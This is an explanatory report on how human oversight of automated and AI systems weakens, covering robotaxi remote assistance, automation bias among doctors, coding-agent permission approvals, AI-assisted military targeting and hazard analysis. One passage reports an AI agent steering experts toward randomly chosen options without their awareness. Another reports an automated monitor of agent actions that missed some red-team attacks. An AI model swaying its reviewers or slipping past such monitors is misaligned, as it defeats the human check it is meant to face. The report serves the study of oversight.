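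Remote assistance was only part of Waymo's problem with school buses. The company had recalled the 3,067 cars in December 2025 because of earlier incidents. Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is now examining whether that recall worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* adds that the inquiry began on 6 November 2026 and covers 2,895 cars. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo said it had finished installing the corrected software.

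On freeways, the software has sometimes failed to recognise a danger. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo paused its freeway service and recalled all 3,871 cars in its fleet. The company said in its filing that the cars might fail to recognise a construction zone, or give too much priority to avoiding other hazards. If the software did not recognise a construction zone, the zone would not prompt it to request help from a remote agent. An agent would not notice the mistake either, because agents watch only cars that have requested help.

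Waymo's cars returned to freeways in July after a software update, but three entered another construction closure in November. Another Waymo car tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 so that workers could clear debris. Several officers had to block the car with their vehicles, and the California Highway Patrol said it had no communication with Waymo about the incident. A human driver could have understood an officer's gesture or shouted order, but police facing a driverless car need a quick way to reach someone who can stop it.

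### Rules and investigations

The DMV responded on 11 November by banning Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problems. Waymo also restricted its freeway service in other states. The DMV imposed the ban under rules it adopted in April 2026, which let it restrict part of a company's operations instead of suspending its whole permit. The rules also allow police to cite companies for their cars' traffic violations.

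A targeted ban suits the evidence because it removes the cars from roads that the published crash comparison does not cover and leaves them on the streets where they appear to prevent many injuries.

Regulators have given less attention to remote assistance itself. In February 2026, Carter (2026), a Republican representative, asked the Department of Transportation to investigate the use of remote staff based abroad. On 31 March, Markey (2026), a Democratic senator, asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' remote operations more broadly. Markey's office had found that no federal standards governed staff qualifications, response times or overseas staffing.

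Much of this political attention has gone to where the agents work and which licence they hold. These are reasonable concerns, but addressing them would not have prevented the backlog in San Francisco. To prevent another, a regulator would need to know how many requests a fleet makes in its busiest hour, how long the slowest answers take, and how often agents answer wrongly. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their staff help the cars, so outsiders cannot yet do even the simple staffing calculation for a real fleet.

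## 2018 to 2026: People who approve what an AI proposes

Waymo's remote agent in Austin had to answer a question about a school bus, but many people who work with AI now receive a proposed answer along with the question and only have to approve it. A radiologist sees a scan on which software has already marked a suspected tumour, a military planner gets a list of possible targets, and a programmer sees the command that an AI agent is about to run.

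Reviewers used to examine the evidence and form their own judgement, but now they decide whether the AI's judgement looks acceptable. Organisations count the reviewer as a barrier against the AI's mistakes, but the proposal can sway the reviewer, proposals can arrive faster than anyone can check them, and the reviewer can lose the skill that checking requires. A hazard analysis that records only "a person approves each decision" would leave out these three problems.

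### How wrong advice affects experts

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestions and skip checks that might contradict them. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a randomised experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists sorted mammograms into standard categories by how suspicious they looked. Software suggested a category for each mammogram, and some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The radiologists were correct about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and 45.5% among very experienced ones.

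Those figures compare right advice with wrong advice, so they don't show how the readers would have done without advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 20 brain scans, reading each scan once with AI marks and once without. For the scans on which the software marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the table gives the share of readings that rated the scan as unremarkable.

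| Readers | Without AI | With a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63% (19 of 30) | 23% (7 of 30) |
| Moderately experienced | 60% (18 of 30) | 47% (14 of 30) |
| Very experienced | 63% (19 of 30) | 63% (19 of 30) |

This is weak evidence that experience protects people, because each group had only three readers. Wrong advice clearly affected the expert mammogram readers. But inexperienced readers did worst in both studies, and they are the people a hospital might most want to help with AI.

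Neither experiment shows that AI makes diagnosis worse overall, because the researchers chose how often the advice was wrong. Suppose a reader is right 70% of the time alone, 80% with correct advice and 20% with incorrect advice. The software raises the reader's average accuracy if its advice is correct more than five times in six. The hospital would then see accuracy rise, even though a few patients would suffer from mistakes the reader would not have made alone.

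Advice can also sway experts when neither option is wrong. Anthropic had 50 experienced analysts use its programming agent, Claude Code, to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, the analysts made four decisions about method, each between two reasonable options. The researchers had randomly chosen which option the agent would argue for. Analysts picked that option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. When explaining their choices, 77% reused the agent's arguments, but only 15% said the arguments came from an AI.

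TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* objects that accepting a sound argument for a defensible option doesn't mean giving up one's own judgement. The agent also had less effect on the final recommendation. 54% of analysts recommended expanding the programme when the agent favoured expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured something else. Still, a reviewer who has absorbed the machine's reasoning is no longer an independent check on it, and may not realise this. About half of the analysts who answered a closing questionnaire thought the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

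### Colonoscopy with and without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that doctors found more adenomas with AI in many randomised trials, especially very small ones. In an Italian trial, the share of patients with at least one detected adenoma rose from 40% to 54%.

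Not every trial has found this benefit. *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice* found no significant improvement in adenoma detection in its randomised trial, although doctors using AI did find more of another type of growth. Researchers don't yet know whether finding more tiny adenomas prevents cancer deaths. Doctors using AI also remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, and many of those removals may be unnecessary.

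*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of how doctors who had become used to AI performed without it. The study followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres and compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

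Nobody randomised the doctors or the patients, so the cause is uncertain. The later patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or detection may have varied with the season or already been falling. The researchers adjusted for several factors and still found a decline, but differences they did not measure could still explain it. The review calls the result an early signal and found no other direct evidence of skill loss from medical AI.

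Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
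|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Detection did not differ significantly between the first and last phases in either group, so the trial found no lasting gain or loss of skill.

This doesn't contradict the Polish result, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. They cite a study in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance when they used AI to look for polyps. That habit could carry over to the next patient but might not last.

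The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real decline. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors had gained an average of 17 months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a decline. Some of them also did few colonoscopies in that phase.

A clinic with both the Italian gain of 14 points with AI and the Polish loss of 6 points without it would find more adenomas overall if it used AI for more than 30% of patients. Patients examined without AI would still be worse off than before the clinic bought it. The two figures come from different places and may never occur together, but the example shows why a hospital should track the two groups of patients separately.

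In software work, people may never learn what a reviewer needs to know. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a study by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them understanding the code less well. When they later had to extend the code without the agent, they lost most of their advantage.

### More actions than anyone can check

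A coding agent reads files, writes code and runs commands, and may stop to ask permission for some of these actions. Reviewing the finished code is not enough, because the agent can delete data or leak a file containing passwords without leaving a trace in the code.

The volume of this work is growing quickly. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic found that by August 2026 its agents were working six times as many hours as its employees. Even a non-technical employee would have needed half the working day to read everything their agents produced.

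Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most commands are safe, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. By contrast, they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse when considering a larger decision.

To measure how well people check individual commands, the company had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task. During each session, researchers replaced the text of one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Therac-25 operators had learned to clear pauses in much the same way, after seeing dozens of harmless ones in a day.

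The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose command could wipe a real database. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of these requests with an automated check. But its finding fits what developers report about themselves.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

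Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many problems they heard about and how many actions they approved. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action in the survey. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, so the percentages may not apply to developers in general.

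Supervision also changes with experience. The Decoder reports Anthropic's finding that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. Some of the difference could also arise because people who distrust the agent stop using it.

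Interrupting works well when an agent misunderstands a task and spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, but it doesn't help if a single command deletes a database before anyone has read the command. A developer who switches to this style of supervision therefore loses protection against fast mistakes.

### Outdated data and faster targeting

Armed forces were attacking the wrong buildings because of outdated information long before AI. Selecting targets faster can make this hazard worse even if the data are as accurate as before. Suppose one record in 500 is out of date. If planners approve 50 targets a day and catch 90% of the outdated records, they order one mistaken strike every 100 days on average. If software lets them approve 1,000 a day but they catch only half of the outdated records, they order one every day. Mistaken strikes become 100 times as frequent because planners approve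 20 times as many targets and miss five times the share of outdated records.

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US air campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab and its grounds. More than 150 people died, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. Reports based on the Pentagon's investigation put the death toll at around 120 children, while Egypt Independent reports that Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults.

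The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. The school building had once been part of the Iranian base next to it, and officers at US Central Command had used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency to set the target coordinates. Satellite images showed walls between the school and the base by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings by 2018. An American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

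The data problem was therefore years old when planners began using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. According to a Bloomberg report on the investigation, summarised in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, Maven had helped to cut much of target preparation from hours to minutes, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff relied heavily on Maven and expected it to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that work to reduce civilian harm, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site.

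AI's share of responsibility is in dispute. Palantir denies that it was responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reports do not show that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school. The head of Central Command has said people kept final authority over targets.

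A CNN report suggests a different failure. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". If so, at least some people ignored a warning rather than trusting software to provide one. Both accounts could be true of different people or stages. A slower process also might not have spared the school, because officials had reviewed the building again after 2019 without correcting the database.

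These details come mainly from anonymous officials. Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the Pentagon's findings, and The New Indian Express later reported that the full investigation was still unpublished. A UN-backed mission submitted a report that, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The White House dismissed the UN body behind the mission.

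Software could also make such mistakes less likely. Planners could use the time it saves to check each target, and a computer can compare far more records than a person. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-check the intelligence behind a target, and one person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that these had already found anomalies. But that protection would weaken if commanders used all the time saved to approve more targets.

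### Remedies for weak review

The simplest remedy, warning people that the machine can be wrong, failed in an experiment with chest X-rays, in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even after learning the system was unreliable. Payment doesn't help much either. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered hard questions and could always say they didn't know. Wrong AI suggestions cut accuracy to about a third of its level without AI and nearly doubled people's confidence. Rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

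**An independent first judgement.** People might resist a bad proposal better if they first formed their own view. In Anthropic's experiment, some analysts stated a preference before the agent argued for an option. When it argued for the other option, they still switched 60% of the time, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. Analysts overall followed the agent in 86% of decisions, so having a view first may have helped. But the researchers did not randomly assign analysts to state one.

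A stronger version of this remedy is to keep the person's judgement separate from the AI's. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes screening programmes in which two radiologists read each mammogram, and AI could replace one of them as an independent reader. If the remaining radiologist cannot see the AI's answer before committing to their own, any disagreement stays on record and can be investigated. A person must still read every case in full, so this is of little use to a programmer who faces hundreds of commands a day.

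Another approach is selective review, in which people check fewer actions so that they can check the important ones properly. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI system examines each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again. Anthropic tested this system on the 1,053 dangerous commands from its study, and it blocked 937 (89%).

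The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. A person who approved every action after the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, so such a reviewer would not be a substantial second barrier. Even after Anthropic strengthened auto mode, it missed 7% of a set of attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had designed to find its weaknesses. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

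Code reviewers are making a similar change. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes trying to minimize human review time without increasing incidents or the number of changes the team has to undo. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues more generally that mandatory human review is now hard to defend, except in high-stakes cases such as security-critical code in regulated systems.

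Counting incidents and undone changes is a sensible way to measure common faults, but if a fault is rare and severe, a team could reduce review for years before it saw any harm in those counts. Selective review may also weaken the skill it depends on, as the people who review only the most dangerous changes come to understand less of the surrounding code each year. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes about 90% of the team's code and that, according to the team, nobody keeps a complete mental model of it.

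Another protection is to make actions reversible, which reduces the consequences of a mistake instead of relying on someone to catch it. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers were limits on agents' actions, visibility into them or ways to undo them.

**Practice without AI.** Bainbridge recommended that operators of automated plants regularly control them by hand, and hospitals could similarly have doctors who use AI regularly work without it. In the Norwegian trial, which is the closest to a test of this, doctors went back to working without AI and their detection rates did not fall significantly. But the trial had no comparison group that kept using AI, so it cannot show that regular practice preserves skill. A hospital could test this by randomly assigning some doctors to work without AI for several weeks a year,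 then comparing how well they and the other doctors perform without it. Patients seen in those weeks would lose any benefit from the software. In Norway, it helped less experienced doctors most, and they also have the most to learn from practising without it.

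## 2018 to 2026: Requiring a new hazard analysis when the team changes

The human side of a team can change while the machine stays the same. For example, software developers can stop approving their agent's commands, or a robotaxi company can halve its remote staff. Whether anyone must then repeat the hazard analysis depends on what counts as a change under the rules. Most safety rules deal with products, so fitting a new motor is more likely to count than removing a person from the team.

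A standard may require engineers to analyse a change without explaining how. In *Change Impact Analysis as required by safety standards, what to do?*, Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues pointed out that the International Electrotechnical Commission had published standards for fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP, but none for change impact analysis.

### Safety cases and the people in them

Several of the newer rules rely on a safety case, an argument that breaks a claim such as "this robot is safe enough to work in this office" into smaller claims and supports each one with evidence such as test results. The overall claim holds only for a stated use and setting. If the evidence assumes that a trained person watches the robot, removing that person undermines the argument even though the robot is the same.

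*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists common criticisms of safety cases: engineers get little guidance on building a sound argument, tend to favour evidence for the conclusion they want, and have no good way to express how unsure they are. This bias is a particular danger when a change saves money, because the engineer writing the safety case may already know which conclusion the organisation wants.

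York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build a safety case for an autonomous system in eight stages. Developers first define what the machine will do by itself and which responsibilities it shares with people. They use this definition to find hazards and set requirements, and revisit earlier stages when new information affects them. Removing a supervisor during development should therefore trigger a new analysis, even if the software stays the same. But the guidance covers only work done before the system enters service, so it would not prompt a new analysis if an operator cut staff two years later.

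SACE also concentrates on the machine's decisions. For a robot that may meet an obstacle, the analyst lists the robot's options, such as continuing, slowing down, going round or stopping, and tabulates each one against whether the obstacle is there and whether the robot has detected it. To study a change in supervision, the analyst would have to add a similar table for what the supervisor believes. The guidance does cover handovers, with the example of a self-steering ship that returns control to a crew that may not be ready.

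**ISO 21448** covers hazards in road vehicles that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a camera might fail to recognise a pedestrian in low sun, or a driver might misuse a function in a foreseeable way. If a new version of a car lets the driver look away from the road, the driver's likely mistakes change, so engineers who follow the standard should repeat the analysis. It is less clear whether the standard calls for a new analysis when the change is outside the car. A company that assigns each remote helper twice as many cars has not changed what any car is meant to do, so it could conclude that its analysis still holds.

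**UL 4600**, a standard from the American safety organisation UL (2023), covers the safety cases of vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires developers to identify the human contributions that the case relies on, such as inspections, and to consider changes over the vehicle's whole life. Developers should therefore review the case if they remove an inspector. But the standard does not cover how to ensure that people do their part well. If a car wrongly hands control to an occupant with three seconds' warning, the standard covers the wrongful handover but not whether three seconds was long enough. It also excludes the safety of remote driving to the extent that it depends on the remote driver.

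UL's *Intent and key principles* explains that the standard addresses the lack of a human operator to deal with faults, so these limits are deliberate. But driverless fleets still depend on people, as the backlog of requests during San Francisco's power cut showed. A company could follow UL 4600 and still need another method to check whether it has enough helpers.

### The EU's "substantial modification"

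The EU's old machinery directive left manufacturers and other specialists to judge which modifications required a new assessment, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), defines these modifications more strictly. Euronorm's *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the regulation will apply from 20 January 2027 with no transition period.

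A change is a "substantial modification" only if it meets all these conditions:

- Someone makes it by physical or digital means after the machine has gone on the market or into service.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The machine then needs either new protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

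A company that makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's obligations and must assess the machine again. The definition covers known hazards that have grown as well as new ones. But cutting the number of crane operators from four to one does not count, however much the risk rises, because it is not a physical or digital change to the crane. Software that connects one desk to four cranes is a digital change and could count, unless the manufacturer had planned for it.

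The narrow definition spares factories from having to certify machines again whenever they change a rota. The regulation also lets member states make their own rules to protect workers who use machinery, so national law may still require the employer to reassess the risk.

### Criticism of the US military standard

CRUSER's *Beyond Human Error*, a project description from a research consortium at the Naval Postgraduate School, argues that the US military's general safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, does not meet the needs of teams with advanced autonomy. Commanders remain responsible for the team's actions and will avoid even capable machines unless the lines of responsibility are clear. According to the project, no method links the rules that a whole team must obey to software requirements that engineers can verify. The researchers hope to influence the next version of the standard, 882F.

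The criticism is plausible, but it comes from people who want to develop an alternative, and they give no example of an accident that MIL-STD-882E allowed. The standard does take some account of human intervention, because it requires more rigorous checks on software that could cause an accident before anyone or anything can step in. Removing a person who could have stepped in may therefore lead to more rigorous checks, provided the analyst knew what that person could do.

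Analysts often lack knowledge of the wider work system. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, reviewed 22 projects from a York research programme on the safety of AI and autonomous systems. Only one, on AI for the Welsh ambulance service, had used a method to study that wider system. Its researchers observed people and interviewed them about their tasks, tools, organisation and surroundings. Preston and colleagues favour this approach and may have judged the other projects strictly, but one in 22 is low for a programme devoted to safety.

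### One operator for four cranes

The invented crane yard shows what a fuller comparison could involve. After its repairs, the yard has four automated cranes and four operators, who sit side by side at remote desks. Managers want one operator to supervise all four cranes. New software will coordinate the cranes' paths and connect the operator's desk to whichever crane needs help.

*Change Analysis*, a textbook chapter, recommends listing every change, judging its effects, and making "counterchanges" to keep the operation safe. Human Factors 101's *Technical change* suggests identifying which human activities matter for safety and how the change could make them go wrong. The analyst therefore watches several shifts, including one at night and one on a windy day, and asks people what they do that isn't in any procedure.

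| Who | Task with four operators | Written down? | With one operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Correct a crane's steering | Yes | Delayed if another crane needs help |
| Operator | Watch for people under the load | Yes | Removed for three cranes at any moment |
| Operator | Notice an unusual motor noise | No | Removed, because four sound feeds drown one another out |
| Operator | Warn the next desk about a truck driver on foot | No | Removed |
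| Operator | Cover for a colleague who leaves the desk | No | Removed |
| Ground worker | Wave at a camera to stop a lift | No | Delayed until the operator looks |
| Operator | Decide which crane to help first | – | Added |
| Operator | Check which crane the controls will move | – | Added |

The yard loses two barriers against a load hitting someone below: the operator's constant view of each crane and the warning from the operator at the next desk. It also gains two hazard pathways. The operator could send a command to the wrong crane, which was impossible when each desk controlled only one. A crane that needs help could also be left with its load in the air until help comes.

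Waiting is harmless by itself, but the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* warns that unexpected machine behaviour can provoke people to act dangerously. A ground worker with a queue of trucks might walk over and push the hanging load into place. The centre suggests that HAZOP may need extra guide words for robots. "Waiting" would be a useful one here.

The change also makes two loads less likely to collide where the cranes' areas overlap, because the software plans all four paths together.

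The analyst then estimates the harm. The operator is watching the right crane a quarter of the time, and misses 1% of people under its load, as before. The rest of the time, the operator has to respond to an alert and misses 5%. The average is 4%:

¼ × 1% + ¾ × 5% = 4%

The yard considers two counterchanges. Cranes would stop without waiting for the operator when they detect someone under the load. They would also lower a waiting load to the ground once the area below is clear. The table gives harms a year for all four cranes, calculated as in the earlier crane example.

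| Hazard | Four operators | One operator | One operator with counterchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person under the load | 40 × 1% = 0.40 | 40 × 4% = 1.60 | 40 × 0.4% = 0.16 |
| Two loads collide | 20 × 2% = 0.40 | 5 × 2% = 0.10 | 5 × 2% = 0.10 |
| Steering error | 40 × 0.5% = 0.20 | 40 × 1% = 0.40 | 40 × 1% = 0.40 |
| Command sent to the wrong crane | – | 20 × 1% = 0.20 | 20 × 1% = 0.20 |
| Worker approaches a waiting load | – | 30 × 1% = 0.30 | 10 × 1% = 0.10 |
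| Total | 1.00 | 2.60 | 0.96 |

The counterchanges keep total harm about the same as before, and steering errors become the largest hazard. Without the counterchanges, harm more than doubles, and people under the load account for 62% of it instead of 40%.

The counterchanges also affect each other. An automatic stop that reacts to shadows would leave more loads hanging. If this tripled how often workers approached a hanging load, from 30 times a year to 90, it would add 0.6 harms unless the cranes also lowered their loads.

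### Testing the ranking

The recovery figures are the least certain. *Evolving Perspective of Safety, Reliability, and Security of Autonomous Systems* (Morozov, Grimstad and colleagues, 2025) reports that several specialists at a 2024 workshop thought existing models of human error needed adapting for autonomous operations. The figures are too uncertain for the yard to draw any conclusion from the difference between 1.00 and 0.96.

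Varying the assumptions can still show which ones matter. The last column assumes that the automatic stop catches nine in ten of the people the operator misses. If it catches only half, people under the load become the largest hazard again, at 0.8 harms a year, and the total rises to 1.6. The stop must catch at least seven in eight for the new arrangement to be as safe as the old one. Without the counterchanges, the ranking is more stable, because people under the load would remain the largest hazard even if the operator missed half as many as assumed.

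The table also applies only if the cranes need help at different times, but a strong gust could push all four loads off their paths at once. The yard therefore has to check that every crane can stop safely without help in high wind.

### A stopping rule for the trial

Counting injuries in a three-month trial would show little about whether the counterchanges work, because even without them the yard would average only 0.65 harms in that time and would have about a 50% chance of having none.

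Before the trial, the yard could place a dummy under a moving load 100 times. A stop that misses one person in ten should miss about ten dummies, and one that misses a quarter should miss about 25, so the yard could probably tell them apart. But real people crouch, run and carry things, so the yard also needs a rule for the trial.

About ten people will step under a load over three months. Suppose someone reviews the recordings and halts the trial if the automatic stop misses three of those people.

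| Share of people the stop really misses | Chance that the rule halts the trial |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7% |
| 25% | 47% |
| 50% | 95% |

The rule would catch a very poor detector but could easily miss a mediocre one, so the dummy tests are essential. The yard should also halt the trial after any serious injury or any command that moves the wrong crane near a person.

Managers should write these rules down before the trial and have someone who does not benefit from the savings enforce them. The yard must also keep the other three operators employed and their skills current, so that it can bring them back if needed. During the trial, they should wait in another room, because at the neighbouring desks they will call out warnings, and the yard will be testing a larger team than the one it intends to keep.

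### Early signs in service

UL 4600 encourages companies to track safety performance indicators, which test whether the assumptions in the safety case remain true. The crane yard can take its indicators from the comparison:

- the slowest responses to alerts, as well as the average
- how often two or more cranes wait for help at once
- how many people step under a load, and how many of them the operator and the automatic stop each miss
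- how often the operator selects the wrong crane, including mistakes corrected at once
- how often workers approach a waiting load

The analyst can use each indicator to update a corresponding estimate. For example, if workers approach waiting loads 40 times a year instead of ten, that hazard rises from 0.1 to 0.4 harms a year, the same as steering errors cause. Automatic logs are more useful here than voluntary reports, because an increase in reports could mean either more danger or more willingness to report it.

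Participants in the workshop that Morozov and colleagues describe also wanted measures that reveal problems before accidents, and more analysis of near misses. They warned that software updates can introduce new risks, so companies should keep counts from before and after an update separate. *ACCESS* (2024) proposes moving some assurance work into operation and updating the safety case as the system develops. This would help only if the data include people's work as well as the machine's.

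### What injury totals hide in Amazon's warehouses

Amazon's warehouses show why the choice of indicator matters. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) compared warehouses with and without robots, using annual injury records from 141 sites between 2016 and 2020. Robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries, defined as those where the worker missed days of work, and 77% more non-severe ones.

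The same percentage changes can raise or lower total injuries, depending on the mix of severe and non-severe injuries before robots were introduced. A warehouse that starts with 50 of each ends up with 30 severe and about 89 non-severe, so the total rises from 100 to about 119. One that starts with 80 severe and 20 non-severe ends up with 48 and about 35, so the total falls from 100 to about 83.

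An injury total also counts a sprain and a broken leg equally. In the first warehouse, robots reduce overall harm if a severe injury is, on average, about twice as bad as a non-severe one. A company that tracks only lost workdays would make the opposite mistake and see only the improvement.

Robots took over much of the heavy lifting and walking, which probably explains the drop in severe injuries. The remaining work became faster and more repetitive. Carrier Management (2020) reports that workers were expected to handle about 100 items an hour in traditional warehouses and up to 400 in robotic ones. The researchers also read thousands of workers' online posts, in which people who worked with robots found the job less exhausting, but some described burnout or "zoning out" (George Mason University, *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer*, 2025).

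Burtch and colleagues tested the effect of pace using busy periods such as Prime Day and Black Friday. Relative to injuries such as cuts and fractures, sprains and strains increased more at robotic sites than at traditional ones. This is better evidence than a simple comparison of sites, because a difference in layout or local reporting habits would exist all year. It does not rule out other seasonal differences, such as more temporary staff.

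Other comparisons appear to contradict the study. Marketplace's *Amazon automation could be making some warehouse jobs more dangerous* (2020) describes an investigation by the news organisation Reveal, and OnLabor's *Amazon’s approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers* cites figures from a coalition of unions. Retail Brew's *Amazon says new robots will improve safety. Critics aren’t so sure* (2023) gives Amazon's own figures.

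| Who made the comparison | Years | Type of injury | Rate at robotic sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal | 2016–2019 | Serious | More than 50% higher |
| Union coalition | 2019 | Serious | More than 54% higher |
| Burtch and colleagues | 2016–2020 | Severe | 40% lower |
| Burtch and colleagues | 2016–2020 | Non-severe | 77% higher |
| Amazon | 2022 | All recordable | 15% lower |
| Amazon | 2022 | Involving time away from work | 18% lower |

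Much of the disagreement could come from definitions. If "serious" includes injuries that put someone on light duty, it includes many that Burtch and colleagues call non-severe. Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020) reports that Amazon disputed Reveal's classification and said Amazon's own generous recovery time inflated the numbers. Amazon's later figures cover a different year, and the company has an interest in showing that its robots are safe.

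Injury classification could also affect the academic study's results. If robotic sites found light duty for injured workers more readily, some injuries would move from "severe" to "non-severe" without anyone being hurt less. Amazon also did not assign robots to warehouses at random. All these figures may miss injuries that workers deal with on their own. *Half of Amazon's warehouse workers are injured after just 3 years* (Day, 2023) reported that more than two-thirds of surveyed workers had taken unpaid time off to recover from pain or exhaustion.

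An analyst could have foreseen the main problem without these data. Repetitive strain is an old hazard, and comparing workers' tasks before and after the robots arrived would have shown that people were handling several times as many items. But a company can raise a picking quota without altering a machine, so even the EU's new definition of a substantial modification would not require it to repeat its analysis because of a higher quota.

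### Staged deployment or prior analysis

Some problems are difficult to find before people use the real system. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robotic arm for catching space debris that appeared to meet its requirements in simulation, but tests on physical hardware revealed gaps. Neogi and colleagues recommend starting small, which limits the harm from such problems. A warehouse company that introduced robots at a few sites and tracked sprains separately would have had a good chance of noticing a 77% rise before it expanded.

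Rare accidents are much harder to find in a short trial. A hazard that kills one person every ten years has about a 90% chance of causing no deaths in a one-year trial. Some hazards appear only at full scale. A pilot project with ten robotaxis would not have revealed San Francisco's queue for remote help. Other hazards, such as the loss of manual skill that Bainbridge described, take years to develop.

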